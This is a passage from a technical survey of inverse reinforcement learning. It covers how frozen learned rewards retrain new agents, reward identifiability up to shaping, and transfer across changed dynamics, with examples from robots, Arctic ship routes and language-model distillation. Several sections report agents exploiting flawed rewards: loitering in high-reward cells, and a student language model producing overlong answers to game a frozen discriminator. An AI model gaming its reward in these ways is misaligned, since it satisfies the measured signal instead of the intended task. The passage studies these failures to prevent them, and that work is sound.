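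The rewards learned by f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL could train new agents from scratch. These agents reached at least 79% of the expert's return on every robot, and on HalfCheetah the f-IRL agents slightly exceeded the expert's return. Neither method has a clear lead, since f-IRL did better on HalfCheetah and Ant and maximum-entropy IRL did better on Walker2d. The similar results fit the theory, because the two methods share most of their design, including a separate reward network that accumulates corrections. The test was otherwise easy, because the robots and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

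On Ant, the new agents scored higher than the first ones, by 25 points with maximum-entropy IRL. A likely reason is that the first agents trained for only ten episodes after each reward update, while the new ones trained until they stopped improving. The reward was probably already good, but the first agents had not trained on it enough, so their score would have understated its quality.

The AIRL figure is weak evidence about AIRL because it comes from a failed run of one implementation and doesn't show what a successful run would have yielded. Ni and colleagues replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser, TRPO, with SAC to make the comparison fair. After extensive tuning, they could not get it to work on any robot except HalfCheetah, where the first agent reached 19% of the expert's return. They did not retrain on the other three rewards because the first agents had already failed. The HalfCheetah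 reward trained a new agent to a slightly negative return, which on this robot means that the agent ran backwards or that its penalty for control effort exceeded its reward for running.

GAIL is not in the table. Ni and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that its discriminator cannot train a new policy after convergence, and they did not run this test on it.

### When a better first agent leaves a worse reward

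*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that the two scores can move in opposite directions. Its rewards were learned from preferences, not demonstrations. A simulated judge compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The larger the difference in true reward between two clips, the more likely the judge was to choose the one with the higher reward. A network learned a reward that explained these choices, and the agent then trained on this reward and supplied new clips. As in IRL, the agent's own behaviour determines much of the data used to learn the reward.

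On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 2,000, spread over 50 rounds, and varied only the first agent's total training, from one million to eight million steps. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the first agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse.

The clips used in the comparisons may explain why. With a budget of eight million steps, the agent trains for about 160,000 steps between rounds of 40 comparisons, so it soon runs well and nearly all the clips show good running. With one million steps, it trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, and the clips come from every stage of learning. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward network in the first case overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to an untrained agent. The complexity of the true reward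 can't be the cause, because they describe that reward as essentially linear in the network's inputs.

This is a failure of *coverage*, meaning that the data omit states a new agent has to pass through. The same should happen in IRL, because the expert's data lie almost entirely in high-reward states and only the first agent's data cover the rest. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) makes a similar point about discriminators, which learn only to separate expert data from the current agent's data. They can be accurate on those two sets and take arbitrary values elsewhere. This matters less for the first agent, because the next update will include any new states it reaches, but a frozen reward gets no more updates to correct those values.

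Some of those values will be too high, and a new agent will seek them out. McKinney and colleagues isolated this second failure in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The true reward favours staying in the inner half. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the data included little from the outer half, and reward networks sometimes gave outer cells a higher value than any inner cell. They computed the new agent's best policy for the frozen reward directly instead of training it by trial and error, so failed reinforcement learning can't explain the results. They used the same temperature as for the first agent, α = 0.1. Some of the new policies did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

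The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalized outputs. All the new policies did at least as well as the first agents. The first agents' own performance had hardly changed, so testing only them would have missed the ensemble's benefit.

A rough calculation shows how averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the outer half has 200 unvisited cells, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1 around a value of 0, and the best visited cell has a value of 2. With one network, the chance that at least one unvisited cell looks better than the best visited one is about 99%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 0.45, and the chance falls below one in a thousand. One false peak is enough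 to ruin a policy that can reach it and stay there. Real networks make similar errors in neighbouring cells and share much of their training data, so the true benefit is smaller. An ensemble makes false peaks rarer but adds no information about the unvisited cells, so a beginner who starts among them still gets no guidance.

In a simpler 10 by 10 grid, however, McKinney and colleagues found that training the first agent longer did not significantly hurt new agents, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a distance measure that ignores shaping and scale. They suggest that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

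Sapora and colleagues improved retraining on rewards learned from demonstrations with three changes to adversarial IRL: an ensemble of reward networks, random resets of the policy during reward learning, and a more stable loss. The resets presumably help because each one puts a beginner's behaviour back into the data. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the agent that is usually trained alongside the reward. It uses a diffusion policy to extract a training signal for the reward directly from the demonstrations, then trains a policy once on the finished reward. That policy's score therefore already measures how well the reward trains a new agent. Coverage remains a concern because the demonstrations mostly show expert behaviour.

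A new agent can struggle to learn from a reward even when that reward has the right optimal policy. Adding a potential-based term changes neither the optimal policy nor the loss that IRL minimises, so minimising the loss does not favour rewards that new agents learn from quickly. *GRACE* reports that its recovered rewards occasionally failed for this reason until the language model added explicit shaping terms. Sapora and colleagues search for a good potential function Φ with evolution strategies, trying random variations, measuring how efficiently new agents learn with each, and moving towards the better ones. This worked better than using a strong policy's value estimates as Φ. They suspect that such estimates are accurate only in states that a strong policy visits, while a new agent needs help in the others.

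### Ships in Arctic ice

In the experiments so far, simulated agents or programs supplied the data and the researchers knew the true reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested rewards learned from real navigators. Their data cover 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker ships through the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about seven kilometres wide. At each step, a ship stays in its cell or moves to one of up to six neighbouring cells. Twenty features describe the ice, wind and waves, the ship, and its position relative to its destination.

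The researchers froze each learned reward and trained new PPO agents on it for 200 rounds of 64 simulated voyages, with no access to the demonstrations. The navigators' true reward is unknown, so the score is the share of held-out voyages in which the agent reaches the destination within 512 steps, averaged over the last 40 rounds. The ships in the test set did not appear in the training data. The table also gives each model's average log-likelihood for the navigators' moves, where values closer to zero mean better predictions.

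| Frozen reward | Prediction of real moves | New agents reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear, maximum causal entropy | −1.76 | 17.5%, after a peak of 38.5% |
| "AIRL" (discriminator's log-odds) | −1.49 | 59% ± 1 |
| The same with hidden context for each ship | −1.62 | 59% ± 5 |
| GAIL discriminator, −log(1 − D) | −1.38 | 62% ± 11 |
| Canonical AIRL, state-only term g | −1.43 | 81% ± 6 |
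| Original code for the hidden-context method | −1.29 | 35% ± 24 |

(Figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.)

Only the second of the two AIRL versions, the canonical one, uses the formula of Fu and colleagues. In the first, the discriminator is an ordinary classifier, and its log-odds serve directly as the reward. It lacks the policy term that lets AIRL separate the reward from the agent, so by the distinctions of the previous section, this reward is closer to GAIL's than to that of Fu and colleagues. The state-only part of the canonical formula, g, trained the most successful agents. The size of its lead is uncertain, because there were three seeds and GAIL's results varied widely, but its direction matches the theory's prediction.

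The first agent's score would have been badly misleading here too, this time by making a useful reward look worthless. For the model with hidden context, the agent trained alongside the reward reached the destination in 4.2% of voyages, less than half the rate of random moves. New agents trained on the same reward after it was frozen reached the destination in 59%. The first agent trained on 32,000 simulated voyages and each new one on 12,800, so too little training doesn't explain the gap. Learning from a changing reward may have held the first agent back.

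The original code for the hidden-context method predicted the navigators' moves better than any other learned reward, but its frozen reward trained new agents unreliably. With one seed, they reached the destination in only 9.3% of voyages, barely above chance. The reward's raw output had grown to the order of a thousand, which can destabilize PPO. Adding a potential-based term built from the model's value estimates raised the average arrival rate from 35% to 43%, so the model had learned some usable signal.

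The agents' high scores are also weaker evidence of the rewards' quality than they appear. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues derived complete routes from the rewards with an exact planner, the linear reward did best, with routes that differed from the real ones by 45.6 km at the furthest point, against 947 km for the log-odds reward called AIRL. The planner used an entropy temperature of 1 and no discounting, whereas the PPO agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and an entropy bonus weighted at only 0.01. A reward that leads one optimiser to the destination can therefore lead another far off course. Reaching port is also a coarse measure of whether a ship has avoided ice as a good navigator would.

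### Can a frozen GAIL discriminator be reused?

The 62% figure contradicts the unqualified claim that a GAIL discriminator cannot train a new agent. The argument behind that claim is that the discriminator becomes constant when the first agent matches the expert perfectly. That argument can still hold, because in practice the first agents do not match the expert perfectly.

In the two-state world, the best discriminator against an agent that still behaved randomly gave a perfect reward. Something similar may have happened in the Arctic. The hidden-context model's discriminator was trained against an agent that hardly ever reached its destination, so training did not push it to become flat, and much of what it learned would have been how navigators differ from a poor agent. If GAIL's training also ended far from a perfect match, its discriminator would have kept a strong signal for the same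 reason. If this explanation is right, a frozen discriminator can be useful because imitation was incomplete, and better imitation could make it less useful.

Scoring the agent by successful arrivals probably helped too. The features include the distance and direction to the destination, so a discriminator that has learned little more than that navigators head towards their destinations can already produce many successful arrivals. Comparing the agent with the navigators' full behaviour would be a harder test, and the theory about stationary rewards concerns that kind of match.

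Evidence from other settings is less favourable. Sapora and colleagues found that retraining with GAIL-style rewards worked poorly on simulated robots. *ASE* (2022), a method for animating simulated characters, notes earlier findings that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often learn unnatural movements that exploit its quirks. *ASE* does reuse a frozen discriminator, but it adds a task reward, and the new policy moves the character through a low-level controller already trained to produce natural movement. Both limit how far the new policy can exploit the discriminator.

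The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Ni and colleagues made. GAIL does not guarantee that its final discriminator will work as a reward, and its performance as one depends on when training stopped and what the score measures. An existing frozen discriminator is worth testing before discarding, but anyone choosing a method in order to reuse its reward has better options, and canonical AIRL was one of them in the Arctic comparison.

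### Loitering and the effect of longer training

The linear reward failed differently, because new agents trained on it learned that staying in high-reward cells earned more than finishing. At first they reached their destinations more often, up to 38.5% of voyages, but the rate fell to 17.5% as they learned this. Reporting the best point in training instead of the last would have more than doubled the reported success rate.

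An agent that receives a positive reward at every step may do better by *loitering* than by reaching its destination. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting 0.1 per step for 512 steps gives a return of about 9.9. Entering the destination cell stops these rewards, so that single move must be worth about 10 for arriving to be the better choice. If the reward is instead −0.1 per step, waiting gives a return of about −9.9, and the agent does best to finish quickly. The two rewards differ by a constant 0.2 per step. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can when the agent controls when an episode ends.

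Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue the opposite for their linear model, on the grounds that the ship's attributes stay constant throughout a voyage, so they only add a constant to the reward and cannot affect the policy. Their proof adds this constant to the value of every action once for each remaining step. But a move into the destination leaves no remaining steps, so the constant does change the choice between arriving and waiting. Their results support this, because the linear model's log-likelihood fell from −1.76 to −1.90 without the ship's attributes, whereas removing an irrelevant constant would have left it unchanged.

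It is less clear why GAIL's agents did not loiter. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive on every step, which should also favour long voyages. The researchers collapsed repeated cells when they prepared the data, so the demonstrations contain almost no waiting. GAIL's discriminator takes the action as an input, so it may have learned to score waiting close to zero. The linear reward takes only the cell as an input, so a ship earns the same amount per step whether it passes through the cell or stops there. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because canonical AIRL's term g also depends only on the state, and its agents arrived most often.

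Loitering is one case of a wider pattern in which a reward works at first but fails under longer optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested for this pattern in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction to a flawed reward written by a person, so these rewards do not come from demonstrations either. They trained new agents with new seeds on the repaired rewards in simulators of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management, for many more steps than the repair had used. The new agents became nearly optimal in all three. With further training, performance improved in the pandemic simulator but deteriorated in the glucose simulator.

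Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for as many steps as reward learning took. This is sensible advice for using such a reward, but it makes the training budget part of the reward's specification, like the entropy temperature. A new agent with a better algorithm could still reach the harmful region in that many steps. Retraining results are more informative when they show the whole learning curve and continue past the point where the agent first performs well.

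### Language models

Two experiments have trained language models on frozen rewards learned from another model's answers. "From scratch" is used loosely here, because the new policy starts from a pretrained model rather than random weights.

*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward by contrasting an expert model's outputs with those of a baseline model. Training a policy on the reconstructed reward raised its score on the true reward from the baseline's 2.15 to 4.41, closing 94% of the gap to the expert's 4.55. Supervised training on the same expert's outputs reached 3.78, closing 68% of the gap. Direct preference optimisation, which treats the expert's outputs as preferred to the baseline's and never builds a separate reward, scored 4.52. Reconstructing a reward therefore did not produce a better policy than this method. *IR³* reconstructs one so that people can inspect it for signs that the expert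 is exploiting flaws in its own training.

In the second experiment, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried to train a smaller model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. They trained this student on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one pass through the data, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for further training of the student. After about 300 steps, the experiment had failed in a familiar way. The student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than its teacher's style called for. The student had never trained on an earlier version of this reward, though it was not a fresh model, since it had supplied the discriminator's negative examples.

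When Ye and colleagues kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Each update could lower the score of whatever the student had begun to exploit. These updates help imitation, but the stability they bring is not evidence that the final discriminator would work once frozen. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's reward in this setting depends explicitly on which student answers were used as negative examples. The frozen discriminator had been trained on one student's answers at one stage, and very long answers were probably rare among them.

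## What demonstrations leave undecided about the reward

A frozen reward can train good agents in the environment where it was learned and still fail when the dynamics change. More data and better training do not always prevent this, because an expert's behaviour in one environment fits many rewards equally well, and those rewards may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

### How much one expert reveals

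Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit. They assumed an ideal observer who knows the expert's policy π_E exactly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and the entropy temperature α. Even then, for any function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward makes π_E optimal and makes v(s) the value of each state:

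r(s, a) = α log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

The expectation is over the next state s' after action a. Demonstrations fix only the term with log π_E, and v is free. In a room with 49 cells and four actions, a reward has 196 entries. The policy has three independent probabilities per cell, because the four sum to 1, so it determines 147 numbers and leaves 49 undetermined, one per cell.

The two terms with v are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v, so demonstrations from one expert determine the reward only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite to general state and action spaces. In that setting, demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined in any situation that optimal behaviour never produces.

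This result depends on the entropy bonus. An expert with the bonus sometimes takes worse actions, and how often it takes each one shows how much worse that action is. An expert without the bonus may always take the same action in a given state. This shows that the action is best but not by how much, so the reward is much more ambiguous.

### Two actions that trade places

A world with three states can show why shaping matters. From the start, action L leads to state A and action R leads to state B. Both are absorbing, meaning the agent stays there forever. Each step in A gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and B is worth 0. The start is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the expert takes L.

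If the reward is instead the expert's advantage, L earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and R earns 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. Each step in A earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and each step in B also earns 0. Without the state-only restriction, AIRL's F approaches this reward. At α = 1 the expert picks R about once in 8,100 trips, so the logarithms of its probabilities of picking L and R are almost exactly 0 and −9.

In the source environment, an agent retrained on either reward goes left and earns 9, so retraining there does not distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the target environment swaps the actions, so L leads to B and R leads to A.

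| Frozen reward | Choice and true return before the swap | Choice and true return after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage (L: 0, R: −9) | L, 9 | L, 0 |
| State-only (1 in A) | L, 9 | R, 9 |

The advantage reward contains the instruction "go left", which was good advice only while A was on the left.

The advantage reward is the true reward plus a shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is the value of each state. The failure occurs because this term is stored as a number attached to each action, computed from the state the action led to before the swap. If the target environment instead recomputes the term from the state the agent actually reaches, L scores −9, R scores 0, and the agent correctly goes right, so shaping alone does not cause the failure.

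### AIRL's theorems on state-only rewards

This problem led Fu and colleagues to make AIRL's reward term g a function of the state alone. They call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in that set. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward r depends only on the state, that the source dynamics are *decomposable*, and that IRL finds a state-only reward r' with the same optimal policy as r. Under these assumptions, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

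The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state has both as possible next states, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy differ by shaping, for some function f of the state:

r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[f(s')] − f(s)

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of f after a step from s must be the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics, f must be equal at all states reachable from s in one step. Links between states extend this equality to the whole environment, so f is constant and r' equals r plus a constant. Adding this constant does not change which policies are optimal, as long as the agent cannot choose when an episode ends.

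In the three-state world, A and B are linked because both follow the start, so state-only IRL recovers the correct difference of 1 between them. No move leads to the start, so it has no links and its reward is undetermined. It could be 100 without changing anything the expert does. This makes no difference after the swap. But if the target environment also let the agent wait at the start, the agent would wait there forever. A waiting action in the source environment would have linked all three states and determined the start's reward relative to A and B.

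Fu and colleagues also state a converse, Theorem 5.2, that any reward r'(s, a, s') that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is too strong, because the true reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state and still has the right optimal policy under all dynamics. The counterexample in their proof, a three-state swap much like the one above, uses a reward that depends on the state and the action. The conclusion is right for such rewards, because when actions have no effect, an entropy-regularised agent chooses evenly among them under a state-only true reward but not under a reward that differs between actions.

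Fu and colleagues tested the theory in randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward is 1 for acting in one state. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while AIRL with access to the action recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new dynamics and computed the best policy for each frozen reward. The state-only reward did as well as the true one, and the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random moves.

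Cao and colleagues found a gap in the theorem when the dynamics are random, because f can have equal expected values without being equal at every possible next state. In their extreme case, a world with a single action and every transition possible is decomposable, but the expert has no choices to make, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. They prove that decomposability is the exact condition when the dynamics are deterministic, and also when each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. In general, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action.

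### When the true reward depends on actions

The state-only restriction has a cost. Suppose L and R both lead to A, but R uses more fuel. The expert will mostly choose L, and no state-only reward can explain that preference, because the two actions have the same consequences. Cao and colleagues turn this observation into a test. A state-only reward fits a policy exactly only if some function v satisfies, for every state s and action a,

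α [log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(a₀|s)] = γ ( E[v(s') | s, a] − E[v(s') | s, a₀] )

where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so an arbitrary policy will usually fail the test. If it does, they suggest the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible.

In Fu and colleagues' imitation results, AIRL's first agent on HalfCheetah scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one, against 1,811 for the expert. HalfCheetah's true reward includes a penalty for control effort, which a function of the state cannot express directly. That may not fully explain the drop, because Ant has such a penalty too and its score fell much less, from 1,239 to 1,089. A designer who learns from one environment may therefore have to choose between a reward that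 can represent penalties on actions but may be shaped and one that transfers but ignores those penalties.

### Testing a proposed rank condition

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify. They propose a single test in its place. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, averaged over that policy's actions. Their condition is

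rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They present it as necessary and sufficient for AIRL's state-only reward to equal the true one up to a constant.

Their proof begins like that of Theorem 5.1. The difference b(s) = r'(s) − r(s) must equal γE[f(s')] − f(s) for every action. They average this equation over the policy's actions to get (γP − I)f = b, then argue that if the rank condition holds and γ approaches 1, f must be constant, and therefore b must be too.

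This argument has two gaps. First, Fu and colleagues could show that f is constant only because the equation holds for each action separately. Averaging removes that requirement, so every f satisfies the averaged equation for some b. Second, Zhang and colleagues solve the equation with b set to zero, although b is the unknown difference they need to prove is constant. Also, γP − I always has full rank when γ is below 1, so the condition can hold only in the limit.

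The rank of P − I equals |S| − 1 exactly when the agent ends up in the same part of the environment wherever it starts. This has no direct connection to whether the agent's actions reveal a preference, as three small example environments show.

| World | Rank condition | Decomposability | Do demonstrations settle a state-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, with a random next state whatever the action | Holds | Holds | No |
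| Two states that alternate whatever the action | Holds | Fails | No |
| Start, A and B, with an extra action for waiting at the start | Fails | Holds | Yes |

The world in the top row comes from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024). Every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The expert gains nothing by preferring one action, so under any state-only reward it chooses all actions with equal probability. If the true reward is 1 in state 1, its negative also fits the demonstrations perfectly. The bottom row shows that the rank condition is not necessary either. States A and B are both absorbing, so where the agent ends up depends on where it starts, but the links still determine the reward.

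A correct rank test compares the actions instead of averaging them. It subtracts every other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. The stack must have rank |S| − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requirement is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' exact condition for state-only rewards. In the three worlds, the stack has rank 0, 0 and 2, but the required ranks are 1, 1 and 2.

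Zhang and colleagues also argue that their condition nearly always holds in large environments. They draw each row of P at random from all possible probability distributions. One singular value of P − I is then exactly zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the rank is |S| − 1. But this model lets an agent jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas real movement is mostly local. For a robot that wanders at random along a corridor of 49 cells, the second-smallest singular value is about 0.002, far closer to zero than to 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to a limited number of obstacles, but even if the condition is common, it is of little use because it doesn't guarantee transfer.

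From this analysis, they conclude that AIRL's design does not cause poor transfer, and they recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for training the new agent. The advice may be good, but the rank argument does not support it, so it needs support from transfer experiments.

### What a second environment adds

Demonstrations under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity even if the reward depends on actions. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts who share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors determine that reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this requirement in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the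 same wrong reward in both.

If an expert in the three-state world also demonstrates after the swap, it goes right. The advantage reward predicts left, so it no longer fits. A reward that fits all the demonstrations would still fit if we added a constant to every reward value, or the same amount to both moves from the start. The experts cannot reveal the second amount because each must make one of those two moves and never returns to the start.

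Rolland and colleagues give a test that a computer can apply directly. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The superscripts 1 and 2 label the environments. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the swap example the rank is 4 instead of the required 5, because of the freedom at the start. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. The condition is then the same as the rank test for a state-only reward from one expert.

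Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, one the agent can't affect, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days doesn't change how any expert behaves, so demonstrations can't reveal it. But missing that bonus does no harm in a new environment where the agent still can't control the weather. Transfer therefore doesn't require identifying the whole reward, only that the remaining ambiguity be harmless in the target environment. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which two experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a third environment.

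### Environments that are almost alike

These rank tests assume that the experts' policies are known exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can pass the test and still leave the reward undecided in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second environment to their two-state world. In the second environment, the chance of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The reward in state 1 is 1, so the expert slightly avoids that action. Any β above zero satisfies Rolland and colleagues' rank condition.

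With β = 0.01 and α = 1, the expert takes the action 49.8% of the time, and would take it 50.2% of the time under the reversed reward. An observer needs about 200,000 choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart at two standard errors. With less data, an algorithm can return the reversed reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then consider a target environment where the agent can stay in state 1 or leave it. An agent trained there on the true reward with α = 1 stays 66% of the time, while one trained on the reversed reward stays 36%.

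They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with *principal angles*. In each environment, the rewards that shaping can add without changing the optimal policy form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a plane through the origin. The true reward is known only up to the addition of a reward from this subspace, which leaves a set of candidates. With two environments, the true reward must lie in both sets of candidates, and their overlap is well defined only if the subspaces cross at a clear angle. The smallest principal angle is always zero because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. The second smallest, θ₂, therefore measures how well the data separate rewards in the hardest direction that matters.

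Suppose each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward. Their Theorem 3.10 then limits the loss of a new agent under any dynamics to

ε = C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large. The guarantee is mainly qualitative, because for Shannon entropy C contains the factor exp(2R / (α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = α = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 500 million.

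With a single expert, the bound contains a term that grows with the *largest* principal angle between the source and target dynamics and does not shrink with more data. A reward learned from one environment therefore has a guarantee only for targets whose dynamics are close to that environment's in every direction. Source environments used together should differ from each other in every direction that matters.

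A gridworld experiment is consistent with the theory. Two experts moved through a grid where wind sometimes pushed one of them an extra cell north and the other an extra cell east. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the wind strength and collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They tested the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action had the effect that a different action had before. Stronger wind during the demonstrations increased θ₂ and improved transfer to both test grids.

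### Picking one reward by assumption

Without demonstrations from a second environment, an analyst can choose one of the matching rewards by making an assumption. Hao and colleagues use a *normalisation*, which fixes the average reward of a chosen "anchor" policy in every state. In medicine, for example, the analyst might assume that giving no treatment has a known immediate reward.

The assumption has to be true for the reward to transfer. In the three-state world, suppose the analyst assumes that R always gives a reward of 0. This is wrong in A, where every action gives 1. The only reward function that fits both the expert and this assumption gives 9 for L at the start and 0 for everything else. An agent retrained on it goes left after the swap and gets a true reward of 0. If the analyst correctly assumes that R gives 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, the same calculation returns the true reward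 function. Both reward functions fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the analyst can't use the demonstrations to tell which assumption is right.

Hao and colleagues take the normalisation as given and study how errors in the estimated reward carry over to the target environment. The usual *modular* approach estimates the reward first and then treats it as known when solving the target task. Their *coupled* approach solves both problems together. In their analysis, errors in the estimated source and target dynamics affect both approaches, but the modular approach has an additional first-order error. Its fitted source values do not exactly satisfy their own Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow, and this mismatch passes directly into the target reward.

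They compared the approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The source data contained 2,500 expert episodes, and the target data contained 25,000 episodes without rewards. At the lowest target temperature, 0.05, coupling reduced the squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the new policy's shortfall in return relative to the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the two higher temperatures, the shortfall fell by about 4% and 1%. Most of the error that coupling removed had evidently not affected the choice of treatment. A policy depends on differences between the values of actions, so an error that is the same for every action in a state doesn't change it.

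The same experiment also shows that a learned reward's distance from the true one can be a misleading measure of how well the resulting policy performs. A variant of the coupled method, which starts from the modular solution and learns a correction, had a squared reward error of 18.6, against 5.6 for the modular method. Yet its policy lost slightly less return, 0.168 against 0.171.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

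If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, an experimenter who can change the environment should choose the changes carefully. Villin and colleagues study this problem with a fixed list of possible dynamics and an expert who can demonstrate under any of them. Rearranging a laboratory table or changing the road conditions in a simulator is often easy, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

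The method has two phases. In the warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right. In the active phase, the algorithm calculates how sensitive the optimal policy in each environment is to each part of the reward. It compares this with the information already collected and selects the environment where the most remains to be learned for the next demonstration. If a part of the reward, such as a shaping term, has no effect on the policy under an environment's dynamics, it cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations there.

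The guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an expert who is optimal at a known temperature. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss under any dynamics P is at most of the order of

d* d_U / (n m) + g⊥(P) B²

leaving out constants and logarithms. In the first term, d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, and d* is a related dimension that also reflects the noise in the expert's behaviour. This term shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In the second term, g⊥(P) measures how much the optimal policy under P depends on directions that none of the available dynamics reveal, and B limits the size of the reward's weights. No number of demonstrations reduces this term. Only a different list of dynamics can, and the term is zero for every environment already on the list.

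Villin and colleagues tested this in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten dynamics. In "uniformly diverse" lists, rewards transfer poorly between all pairs of dynamics, while in "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some pairs are close and others far apart. The researchers then computed policies for 1,000 unseen dynamics and recorded the worst loss, which the table shows multiplied by 100.

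| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two-phase active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL with each dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME (one policy that imitates experts under several dynamics) | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning from one dynamics | 15.1 | 20.0 |
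| IRL from one dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL from one dynamics | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and keeps the same policy when the dynamics change. IRL from one dynamics did worse than cloning on both kinds of list, although the portability argument implies that cloning should be the easiest method to beat. A likely reason is that the retrained agent adapts to the new dynamics and can then pursue the arbitrary part of its reward. The cloned policy does not adapt, which limits how much that ambiguity can harm its performance. The comparison is not evidence against AIRL's theorems about state-only rewards, because the rewards in this experiment could depend on actions.

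On the uniformly diverse lists, varying the dynamics mattered more than choosing them actively. Single-dynamics IRL had a loss of 18.2. Cycling through the dynamics reduced this to 3.2, and active choice lowered it only a little further. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, where some environments are nearly redundant, the two-phase method reduced the loss from 19.6 to 13.6. Skipping the warm-up phase worked slightly better, so the warm-up that the proof requires appears to be longer than necessary in practice.

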